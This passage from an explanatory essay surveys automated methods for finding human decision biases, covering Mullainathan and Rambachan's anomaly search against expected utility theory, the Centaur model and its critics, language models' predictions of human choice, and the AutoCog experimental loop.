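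In both discoveries, the algorithms showed that the theory was missing something and narrowed down where to look, but people recognised the pattern and wrote it into the theory. They could do this because the recorded games and moves contained enough information to reveal the pattern. If a player's choice had depended on something nobody recorded, such as how tired they were, the lookup table would have treated its effect as noise, and the theory could have scored 100% without accounting for it.

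## An algorithm that searches for violations of expected utility theory

Fudenberg and Liang read through the games in which an algorithm had predicted play better than a theory, and found that players avoid risk. A single well-chosen example can show a theory's weakness more clearly, and economists have often revised their theories because of one. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, developed software that produces such examples. It takes a theory and an algorithm that predicts behaviour, then searches for small sets of choices that the algorithm predicts but the theory cannot explain. Each set is a candidate new entry for a catalogue of biases.

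### The Allais paradox

The model for these examples is the Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 as an argument against expected utility theory. A later version in dollars has two problems:

| Problem | Option 0 | Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| B | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

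Many people choose the certain million in A and the chance of $5 million in B. Either choice makes sense by itself. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the certain million in A means that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Choosing Option 1 in B means that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), which is the exact opposite. No utility function satisfies both, however much or little the person likes risk.

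The problems differ only in an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options include in A and neither includes in B. Under expected utility theory, anything both options share should not affect the choice between them.

The common ratio effect is a similar anomaly. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Yet many prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although these are the same options with both chances divided by four.

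Mullainathan and Rambachan call a set of choices an anomaly if the theory cannot explain all of them together but can explain any smaller part of the set. An anomaly is much easier to learn from than a low score on a million decisions, because the failure must come from the few features that differ between the problems. Allais found his example by intuition about how people choose, and the software uses the predictive algorithm in place of that intuition.

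### A contest between the theory and a falsifier

To search for anomalies automatically, the software needs a common way to describe theories. Mullainathan and Rambachan treat a theory as a set of allowed prediction rules. For expected utility theory, each possible utility function gives one rule. They prove that any theory meeting four basic conditions can be described this way and has at least one anomaly. One condition is that further examples can narrow the theory's predictions but never widen them.

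Their first procedure is a contest. A program called the falsifier proposes some choice problems, and the predictor supplies the answers it expects people to give. The theory then picks the utility function that fits those answers best. Next, the falsifier slightly changes the payoffs and probabilities in whichever direction increases the theory's remaining error, and the theory fits again. In short, the contest looks for

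max over problems of (min over utility functions of the average error).

It starts with single problems and moves on to larger sets, so that the anomalies it finds are as small as possible.

Suppose the falsifier proposes the two Allais problems, and the predictor expects 70% of people to choose Option 0 in A and 30% to choose it in B. The difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both problems, so the theory must predict the same share for both, even if it allows for random error. Its best prediction is 50%, which is off by 20 percentage points in each problem. The falsifier would then adjust the problems to try to increase this error.

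Computer scientists use similar methods to find tiny changes to a photograph that make an image classifier label a pig as an airliner. Here the falsifier searches for a set of choices that no utility function can explain.

The contest needs a very good predictor. Mullainathan and Rambachan prove that

error in the contest's result ≤ optimisation errors + 3K × the predictor's largest error,

where K limits how steeply the measure of error can rise. The predictor's largest error on any problem matters here, so a good average is not enough. The falsifier looks for problems where the predictor and the theory disagree, and some of them will be problems where the predictor is wrong.

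### Problems that the theory treats as the same

The second procedure, example morphing, uses the fact that a theory often treats different problems as equivalent. In the Allais problems, replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing lowers the expected utility of both options by the same amount. Expected utility theory therefore predicts the same choice before and after the change, whatever the utility function, but the predictor can predict a different one.

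Morphing starts with a random problem and many randomly drawn utility functions. It finds the small changes to the payoffs and probabilities that would leave every function's prediction unchanged, makes the one that most alters the predictor's answer, and repeats. If the predicted majority choice eventually flips, the first and last problems may together form an anomaly.

Both procedures allow for some random error in choices, because without it any predicted share other than 0% or 100% would contradict the theory. They also search a limited family of utility functions. As a final check, Mullainathan and Rambachan therefore kept a result only if no utility function that rises with money could explain the predicted choices without error.

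### A generated pair in full

The researchers first tested both procedures on a simulated person who distorts probabilities much as prospect theory describes, because they already knew some of the anomalies a good search should find. Across three versions of this person, the search produced 309 anomalies, including a more general form of the common ratio effect. One of the new pairs is below, with payoffs and probabilities rounded. The brackets show what each option is worth to the simulated person, calculated from the published formula.

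| Problem | Option 0 | Option 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 (worth $6.86) | $7.17 for certain (worth $7.17) | Option 1 |
| B | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 (worth $6.61) | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 (worth $6.41) | Option 0 |

From A to B, Option 0 gets worse, because its higher payoff becomes less likely. Option 1 gets better, because it still pays at least $7.17 and now has a 55% chance of paying $8.04. Anyone who prefers Option 1 in A should prefer it even more in B. If U stands for expected utility,

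U(Option 0 in B) < U(Option 0 in A) < U(Option 1 in A) < U(Option 1 in B).

The outer two inequalities hold for anyone who prefers more money to less, and the middle one reflects the person's choice in A. Choosing Option 0 in B contradicts this chain.

The simulated person makes this choice because the weights on the two outcomes of each gamble add up to only about 0.85, while a guaranteed amount gets a weight of 1. Uncertainty alone therefore lowers a gamble's value by about 15%. This person would even refuse to swap a guaranteed $7.17 for Option 1 in B, which can never pay less than $7.17.

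The 1992 version of prospect theory also rules out this pattern. Its weights on a gamble's possible gains always add up to 1, so improving a gamble cannot lower its value. If people make these choices, they violate both expected utility theory and its leading alternative, which makes the pair a more valuable new entry than another variant of Allais's example.

### What the search found in real choices

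Mullainathan and Rambachan next trained a small neural network on 8,831 problems from choices13k, the large set of online workers' choices between gambles. On 1,000 other problems, its mean squared error was about 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the share of people choosing an option. In the April 2024 version of the paper, the search produced 881 anomalies for gambles with two payoffs. (The abstract of Mullainathan and Rambachan's September 2025 revision makes the same main claims.)

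| Category | What changes between the two problems | Simulated person | Predictor trained on choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated consequence effect | Each option's worst payoff becomes more likely | 129 | 36 |
| Reverse dominated consequence effect | Each option's best payoff becomes more likely | 46 | 20 |
| Strict dominance effect | The preferred option's best payoff and the other option's worst payoff become more likely | 46 | 72 |
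| Choice of a plainly worse gamble | Only one problem is needed | 83 | 753 |
| Other | Various | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 309 | 881 |

In the first three categories, expected utility theory requires the preference to stay the same after the changes, but the predicted choice reverses. The dominated consequence effect includes the common ratio effect as a special case. In the common ratio problems, both options keep a quarter of their original chances and otherwise pay nothing. The researchers knew of no earlier description of the other two kinds of reversal. The worked pair illustrates the strict dominance effect, which accounts for 72 of the 128 reversals.

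The other 753 anomalies are predictions that most people will choose a plainly worse gamble, one that is no more likely than the alternative to pay at least any given amount. According to Mullainathan and Rambachan, such choices occur in 14% of the choices13k problems. Inattentive workers could be one cause, but random clicking alone cannot produce a majority for the worse gamble. Prediction error could also contribute. If inattention reduced the share choosing the better gamble to 54%, a predictor that underestimated that share by 5 points would wrongly predict a majority for the worse one.

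Some of these choices could also come from a systematic mistake. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) note earlier research suggesting that people choose worse gambles because they don't see that two descriptions are equivalent, such as two separate 5% chances of a prize and one 10% chance. Gambles with only two payoffs leave little room for this confusion, so it probably does not explain most of the 753.

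For gambles with three payoffs, the search found 1,982 anomalies. Of these, 1,634 were again choices of a plainly worse gamble. Another 128 were reversals, in which the predicted choice moves toward an option that has become worse or away from one that has improved. The researchers did not categorize the remaining 220.

The main example from this group gives some reason to doubt the predictor. According to the predictor, most people will take $4.63 for certain rather than a gamble with a 15% chance of $4.30, a 61% chance of $6.17 and a 24% chance of $8.51. The gamble pays $6.45 on average, and its worst outcome is only 33 cents below the certain amount. A few people might be that cautious, but it is hard to believe that most would be.

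### Testing 60 of the anomalies

To test whether people make the predicted choices, Mullainathan and Rambachan recruited 1,047 participants on the survey website Prolific. They tested 30 reversals with two payoffs and 30 with three. Each participant saw 15 of these reversals, presented as 30 separate choices in random order. Participants who passed the attention checks received $4 plus the outcome of one gamble they had chosen.

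For comparison, the researchers collected results on the classic anomalies from other experiments with real money. The figure for the Allais paradox comes from a meta-analysis by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), and the two for the common ratio effect come from McGranaghan and colleagues (2024). The figure for the certainty effect, a common ratio problem in which one option is certain, comes from Jain and Nielsen (2023).

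| Pattern | Share of people showing it |
|---|---|
| Generated: dominated consequence effect | 11.4% |
| Generated: strict dominance effect | 8.5% |
| Generated: reversals with three payoffs | 7.2% |
| Allais paradox | 16% |
| Common ratio effect | 15.6% |
| Reverse common ratio effect | 12.9% |
| Certainty effect | 8.3% |

Mullainathan and Rambachan describe their violation rates as in line with the classic ones. Their rates are a little lower than most of the classic rates, though more than 15% of participants violated the theory on several individual pairs. After a strict correction for running many tests, the rate was distinguishable from zero for 26 of the 30 two-payoff pairs and 22 of the 30 three-payoff pairs.

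A violation rate above zero is only weak evidence against expected utility theory, however, because careless choices also produce violations. Someone who prefers Option 0 in both problems of the worked pair but picks the wrong option 10% of the time will choose Option 1 in A and Option 0 in B with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, about the rate in the experiment. Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often people would have to make such mistakes for expected utility theory to explain the results. The median was 8.1% for the dominated consequence effect, 4.5% for its reverse, 13.7% for the strict dominance effect and 6.1% for the three-payoff pairs. Mistakes could plausibly explain many of the pairs, but they are a less convincing explanation for the few that would require an error rate of nearly 20%.

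The classic anomalies have the same problem. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment, the common ratio effect was only 2.7 percentage points more frequent than its reverse, which suggests that much of the 15.6% was noise. This comparison is informative because both directions violate the theory. The strict dominance effect can't be checked this way, because a sensible person might make the opposite reversal when one option improves and the other gets worse. A more direct test would offer people a choice between the certain $7.17 and the gamble that pays either $7.17 or $8.04. If a substantial share of attentive people took the certain amount, that would be good grounds for a new entry in the catalogue.

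### How much of the discovery was automatic

The software found the common ratio effect in data about ordinary random gambles, without being told what to look for. It also found two kinds of reversal that specialists seem to have missed in one of the most heavily studied areas of economics. This is good evidence that a program can propose new entries for a catalogue, but weaker evidence that these particular entries describe a systematic error.

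People still did much of the work. They chose the theory, sorted the anomalies into categories, named them, and decided which 60 anomalies to test. They also suggested that the reversals occur because a change in probability matters more near 0% or 100% than in the middle.

The method can only find violations of a theory precise enough to rule out some behavior. Expected utility theory qualifies, but the usual account of the planning fallacy would first need a mathematical form. The search is also limited to the features used to describe each problem. In this case the features were amounts and probabilities, so the method could not have found that people choose differently when a gamble is presented in two stages, as Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1981. To find that effect, researchers would have had to include the presentation as a feature and collect choices made under different presentations.

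Allais considered the choices in his paradox reasonable and did not accept expected utility theory as the right norm. The strict dominance effect is easier to call a mistake, because the argument against it assumes only that people prefer more money to less and that their preferences aren't circular.

Fudenberg and Liang used a similar idea for games in 2019. They trained an algorithm to predict which games people would play differently from what a theory predicts, then used it to generate new games where the theory was likely to predict poorly. Mullainathan and Rambachan regard this as an approximate version of their contest, adapted to theories of games. Such a game shows where a theory predicts poorly, while an anomaly rules out every utility function. Researchers had to interpret the results in both cases.

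Software may take over more of this interpretation. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a general four-step procedure: score each case, compare cases with high and low scores, name what separates them, and test the result on new data. People or language models can do the naming.

This broader procedure does not need a formal theory. In one of Dell and Rambachan's examples, Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges in a North Carolina county would detain before trial. The defendant's mug shot was the most important predictor, and known facial features left about 78% of its predictive signal unexplained. The researchers then altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted risk of detention, so that people could compare two versions of a face and name the difference. Dell and Rambachan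 point out that nobody can list in advance every feature such a search might reveal, although people can recognise one when they see it.

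## Centaur: one language model trained on the choices of many experiments

Mullainathan and Rambachan searched for anomalies using a predictor trained only on data about gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a large language model trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments of many kinds. Centaur can forecast choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words, so a system could use it to look for gaps in a catalogue of biases without first collecting a large data set for each task.

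### The data and the training

The training dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, options, responses and any feedback. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and most participants come from rich Western countries.

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They left these fixed and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. If a layer of the original model turns its input X into XW, the adapter changes the output to

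Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where W is the original table of numbers, L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables, and α sets how much the adapter counts. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ with a width of 8 hold about 131,000 between them. Across the whole model, the adapters added only 0.15% to the number of parameters.

Training took about five days on one graphics processor. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training score, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than what experimenters wrote.

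### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual response, averaged over responses, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69, and a score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual response a probability of about 64%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing cognitive models |
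|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets, not spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure (three options, not two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models, which included a version of prospect theory, in all but one experiment. If we treat Centaur's score (0.44) as the best achievable and guessing between two options (0.69) as the naive rule, the cognitive models are about (0.69 − 0.56) / (0.69 − 0.44) = 52% complete.

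The other tests are less demanding than they seem. Psych-101 has no three-option experiments of this kind, but it has some with two options and some with more than three. The cognitive model in that test used parameters from a two-option task and scored little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10 with three options, so much of Centaur's lead is due to the cognitive model's poor predictions. In the logic test, Centaur clearly improved on Llama. But if every response was a choice among five answers, as in ordinary law school admission questions, random guessing would have scored 1.61.

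Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole sessions by feeding its own choices back into the text. This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, because small errors can accumulate. In a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

### Scientific regret minimisation

Centaur's forecasts do not name a bias or give the conditions in which it appears. To derive a readable theory from these forecasts, Binz and colleagues used scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths had developed for moral dilemmas and described in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019).

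Agrawal and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. They analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory, which had 22 parameters, gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties if the car had to swerve or the pedestrians were crossing illegally. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters and the same information predicted the decisions better once it had enough data, so the theory was missing something systematic.

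The usual next step is to examine the cases where the theory and the data differ most. In a very large data set, many of these cases are noise. The largest gap came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, more than 99% of 649 people let the car kill the humans. The theory strongly predicted the opposite, and so did the network, which suggests that the error was in the record rather than the theory.

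Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network's predictions instead of the data. Their reason is that

average squared gap from the data = average squared gap from the truth + variance of the noise.

Suppose a theory is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, and each dilemma has 25 answers that split about evenly. Chance then moves the observed share by about 10 points, so the squared gap between the theory's prediction and the observed share averages 25 + 100 = 125, and 80% of that is noise. If the network is typically wrong by 3 points, and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, the squared gap between their predictions averages 25 + 9 = 34, and about three quarters of that is the theory's own error. "Regret" here means an error that a better theory could have avoided.

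The original theory had only added up individuals. The comparison led Agrawal and colleagues to add principles for dimensions on which the two groups differ, such as sex and age. These principles closed much of the gap between the theory and the network, and the theory remained readable. The researchers also found three subtler effects, concerning criminals, age and responsibility, and confirmed them in new preregistered experiments.

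### From expert ratings to a revised rule

Binz and colleagues applied the procedure to an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product either positive (1) or not (0). The original study had considered three strategies:

| Strategy | Weights on the experts' ratings, most reliable first |
|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
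| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Take the best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

Under take-the-best, the most reliable expert who rates the products differently decides, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together.

The researchers gave the choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and asked for an explanation. It produced several, and they picked one that combined two known heuristics: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if the numbers are equal, follow the most reliable expert. They wrote this as a formula and fitted it to the choices. Its Akaike information criterion, which is lower for a better fit and higher for more parameters, was 181.7. This was better than the three original strategies, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule still missed much of the pattern in the choices.

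The researchers then inspected the ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. For example, suppose the best expert alone likes product A, and the two least reliable experts alone like product B. The rule picks B by two ratings to one, but some people pick A. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a blend, giving take-the-best a weight of σ and equal weights a weight of 1 − σ. In the example, A's advantage is

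σ × (1 − 0.375) + (1 − σ) × (1 − 2) = 1.625σ − 1,

so someone with σ above about 0.62 prefers A. The blend scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

DeepSeek-R1 supplied a verbal idea and Centaur supplied the comparison, but people chose the idea, formalised it, recognised the pattern in the ten choices and wrote the revision. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) tries to automate more of this work by training language models to state theories of risky choice in words.

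Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine heuristics instead of using weighted adding. The formula doesn't quite support this, because the blend is also a weighted sum. With σ at 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The same choices could come from people who mix two heuristics or from people who add up ratings with different weights from those in the original study. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers used only the participants held out of Centaur's training. The data set had fewer than 100 participants, so the 10% rule would leave fewer than ten.

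### Digits, buttons and shortcuts

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on simple tasks outside its training data. Cathleen O'Grady (2025) describes the results in the *Science* news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a test of reaction time, Bowers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond. The critics' paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and that its developers had not tested it severely.

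This matters for a catalogue because many biases probably come from limits on memory and time. If someone used Centaur as the reference for testing a theory of short-term memory, the procedure would count the theory's correct limit of seven digits as an error.

Another criticism is that Centaur may ignore the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task information from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised cognitive models even without a description of the task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

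Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they removed the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted J throughout and scored badly. When they removed everything except the sequence of button presses, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

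Removing the instructions is a weak test because the remaining text reveals much of the task. In one experiment, Centaur can still read that the person rejected a tree in the North garden and would have earned 50 points by accepting it. The button-only result is more troubling. If a person with two buttons repeats the previous press three times out of four, a model using only that tendency would score 0.56, the same as the cognitive models' average in the first test. Repetition is real human behaviour, so it's a legitimate basis for forecasts, but a theory without a record of earlier presses can wrongly appear to be missing a bias. A researcher should give the theory that record before looking for new entries for the catalogue.

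Centaur does not rely only on this shortcut, since it predicted better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. Liu and Ding say their results do not show that the general approach is invalid.

### Prediction and understanding

Some critics would object even if Centaur passed all these tests. The New York Times (2025) quoted two cognitive scientists. Olivia Guest called Centaur's predictions "a red herring" because the developers had not used a theory of cognition to build it, and Gary Lupyan said that the goal was understanding. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly disputes that reproducing behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. An analogue and a digital clock, for example, can show the same time while working differently.

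Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". His team had presented it partly as a tool for finding theories, and such a tool needn't work as people do. The blended rule for expert ratings had to fit people's choices on its own, and that fit doesn't depend on knowing how Centaur made its predictions. But Centaur still has to be right in the cases where researchers consult it, so the memory test is the more serious objection.

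A replacement for human participants would need to meet a higher standard. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) evaluated Centaur in this role in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and, as the title indicates, did not think it was ready. (AlphaFold is the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.) *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. AI agents developed theories using experiments in which Centaur simulated 25 participants each. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments and found that theories from simulated data can generalise to people.

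Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had not heard back by publication. The developers' later work indirectly addresses some of the criticism.

### More data and a much smaller model

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and covers more countries, ages and kinds of task than Psych-101. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses an average of 0.28 standard deviations better than the same model did before its extra training. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in many tasks, such as predicting that a person will press the same button again.

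Other teams have used more kinds of data. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Be.FM adds behavioural science literature, Socrates uses large social surveys with information about the respondents, and HumanLLM uses social media.

The most direct answer to the complaint about missing theory is CORE, which Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built from established ideas about memory and learning. It reads the text of an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds and stores associations in several layers of memory. At each step, every layer forgets a little and then learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. In a version with single numbers,

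new memory = α × old memory + β × (input − α × old memory),

where α sets how much it keeps and β how fast it learns. If the old memory is 4, the input is 10, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the new memory is 3.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 6.8. CORE calculates α and β afresh from the current input, so it can learn quickly in one situation and slowly in another.

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. It predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters. The comparison may favour CORE, since Centaur was originally trained only on the older collection.

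Binz and Schulz also checked whether simulated participants showed the effects reported in the original papers, which is closer to checking a catalogue entry by entry. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects, or 75%. It reproduced all 11 exploration effects, but only 9 of 13 in choices involving risk or delay and 7 of 12 in language and social judgement. It did not reproduce a framing effect in moral dilemmas or people's preference, between two options worth the same, for the one that wins more often. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of the language and social tasks require knowledge that people acquire outside the laboratory, whereas CORE was trained only on experiments.

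Automated software picked out each paper's main effects and the researchers filtered them, leaving 67 effects from 47 of the experiments, so the 75% doesn't estimate how much of human bias the model covers. 100% isn't a fair target either, because six of the missed effects went in the right direction but weren't statistically significant. When the researchers redrew samples from the human participants, some of these effects reappeared in only 65% to 85% of samples.

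### What ordinary language models expect of people

Most AI assistants run on language models that have not been trained on experiments in this way. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five of these models which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 problems from choices13k. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

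When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Among the Llama and GPT models, the more capable ones predicted more rational choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not much closer to people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo's answers sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than when it was asked about people.

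They also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's answers to the same questions. People also tend to treat others' choices as rational, so the model makes the same mistake they do, and a comparison with human judges, like the one Evans and colleagues made, would not reveal it.

All five models are now old, and newer studies mostly test how models choose rather than what they expect of people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory to choices between gambles with stated odds, and found that most models resembled people in their attitude to risk and their weighting of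 probabilities. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context shifted models' choices much as it shifts people's, but that models did not show the instability found in people's sensitivity to price. In *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, Priyadarshini reports a newer study of what models expect of people, in which models still expected people to be more rational in strategic situations than they are.

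The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues points to one likely cause. Developers first train a language model to continue ordinary text, then train it again to be a helpful assistant or to reason correctly. In almost every comparison on Psych-201, the second stage made the model worse at predicting people. The average decline was small, but it grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in tasks about reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that the model picks up human heuristics and biases from text in the first stage, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

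Giving the models facts about each person, such as age, gender, nationality and education, did not help. Predictions changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, and the benefit remained negligible in experiments where age is known to matter. The models already had the person's earlier choices in the session as input, which may have provided most of the useful information in those facts.

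## AutoCog: a system that runs its own experiments and revises its theories

Centaur and the search for anomalies both start from choices people have already made. When either suggests a new regularity, researchers have to design another experiment to check it. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which designs the experiments itself. It keeps two rival theories, looks for experiments where they predict different results, pays people to take part, and replaces the theory that does worse.

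### Three rules for choosing a product

AutoCog's participants choose the better of two products from the ratings of several experts. Beside each expert they see a reliability, which the instructions define as the chance that the expert's rating points to the true quality. Suppose four experts give these ratings, where 1 is positive and 0 is not:

| Expert's reliability | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
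| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |

Centaur's developers analysed the same kind of choice with the same three rules. Take-the-best follows the 90% expert, so the person chooses A. Tallying gives every expert equal weight, and two experts favour each product, so the person guesses. Weighted-additive choice adds the reliabilities of the experts who favour each product. A gets 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 and B gets 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65, so the person chooses B.

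In its experiments, AutoCog looks for pairs like this one, for which the rules give different answers. Because people don't follow any rule perfectly, AutoCog adds random error to each rule, using the Boltzmann formula and a share of pure guesses.

### One cycle of the loop

Each theory in AutoCog consists of a short program and a description in words. The program takes a pair of products and returns the probability that someone will choose each one.

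A cycle begins with two language-model agents, each arguing for one of the two theories. Each agent proposes an experiment (the number of experts, their reliabilities and the pairs of products) and a statistic on which the theories should differ, such as the share of choices that match take-the-best. AutoCog simulates the experiment under both theories and accepts the proposal if 25 participants would be enough to tell the theories apart. If none of an agent's proposals passes, AutoCog uses the last one. Three of the researchers had described this adversarial format two months earlier in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026).

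AutoCog then puts the two experiments online and recruits 25 people for each through Prolific. Each person makes about 96 choices in six to eight minutes and is paid 80 cents. AutoCog calculates every statistic proposed so far on the real choices and on choices simulated from each theory. Another agent reads the results and decides which theory to revise or replace. A different agent writes up to ten versions of its successor, and AutoCog keeps a version only if it reduces the average gap between simulated and real statistics across all the experiments so far.

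AutoCog draws each simulated person's parameters at random from ranges that the theory specifies, and never fits them to a particular person. This makes it harder for a flexible theory to win just because it can fit any data, but a good idea can also lose because the agent chose poor ranges for it.

### Tests on simulated participants

Jagadish and colleagues first tested whether AutoCog could find a rule that the researchers already knew. They simulated participants who followed one of the three rules, started AutoCog with the other two, and ran five cycles. They scored each theory on 24 pairs from an older study by averaging the squared differences between the predicted and true shares of people choosing product B.

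The starting theories had an error of 0.066, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 26 percentage points. The final theories had an error of 0.013, or about 11 points. The better of the two final theories in each run had an error of 0.0025, or 5 points, but that figure overstates the system's performance because the researchers knew the true rule and could tell which theory was closer to it.

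When the researchers replaced half of the responses with coin tosses, the final theories' error stayed about the same, at 0.011. It rose to 0.029 when they replaced three quarters. Given entirely random responses, AutoCog produced a theory of near-random guessing. A second language model also rated how similar the final theories' mechanisms were to the true rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 with the most noise, so theories that predicted well were often only variants of the rule that had produced the data.

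The three rules are all in textbooks, so a language model could propose them from memory. Jagadish and colleagues therefore tried six stranger strategies. In five cycles, AutoCog recovered the strategies of alternating between the two answers, repeating the last answer, choosing at random and, less accurately, following take-the-best in reverse order.

AutoCog had much more trouble with the other two strategies. One consults only the least reliable expert, and the other rejects whatever most of the three standard rules would choose. The reported errors were 0.14 and 0.21, which are large because a theory that predicted an even split for every pair would score at most 0.25. The researchers write that with 20 cycles AutoCog can find theories that behave more like these strategies. This difficulty is a concern for a catalogue because the biases missing from it may well be ones that nobody has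 written about and that a language model is slow to propose.

The choice of experiments mattered most for the unfamiliar strategies. AutoCog recovered take-the-best in all three runs even when the experiments were random. When it chose its own experiments, it recovered the habit of repeating the last answer in all three runs and the reversed take-the-best in two of three, but it never recovered either with random experiments. The number of runs is small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

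### The first run with people

In the first run with real participants, the ratings were 0 or 1, and AutoCog started from take-the-best and weighted-additive choice. It ran ten experiments with 250 people over five cycles. The error of its best theory fell from 0.093 (about 30 percentage points) after the first cycle to 0.0097 (about 10 percentage points) after the last.

The winning theory gives each expert a weight of

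reliability^γ,

where γ varies between people from 0 to 10. With γ at 0 every expert counts equally, which is tallying. With γ at 1 the theory is the same as weighted-additive choice, and at high values the most reliable expert dominates, as in take-the-best. In the example above, a person with γ at 1 chooses B. With γ at 8 the totals are 0.45 for A and 0.44 for B, so the person narrowly chooses A. One number therefore replaces three separate rules, although nothing in AutoCog's scoring rewarded a short theory.

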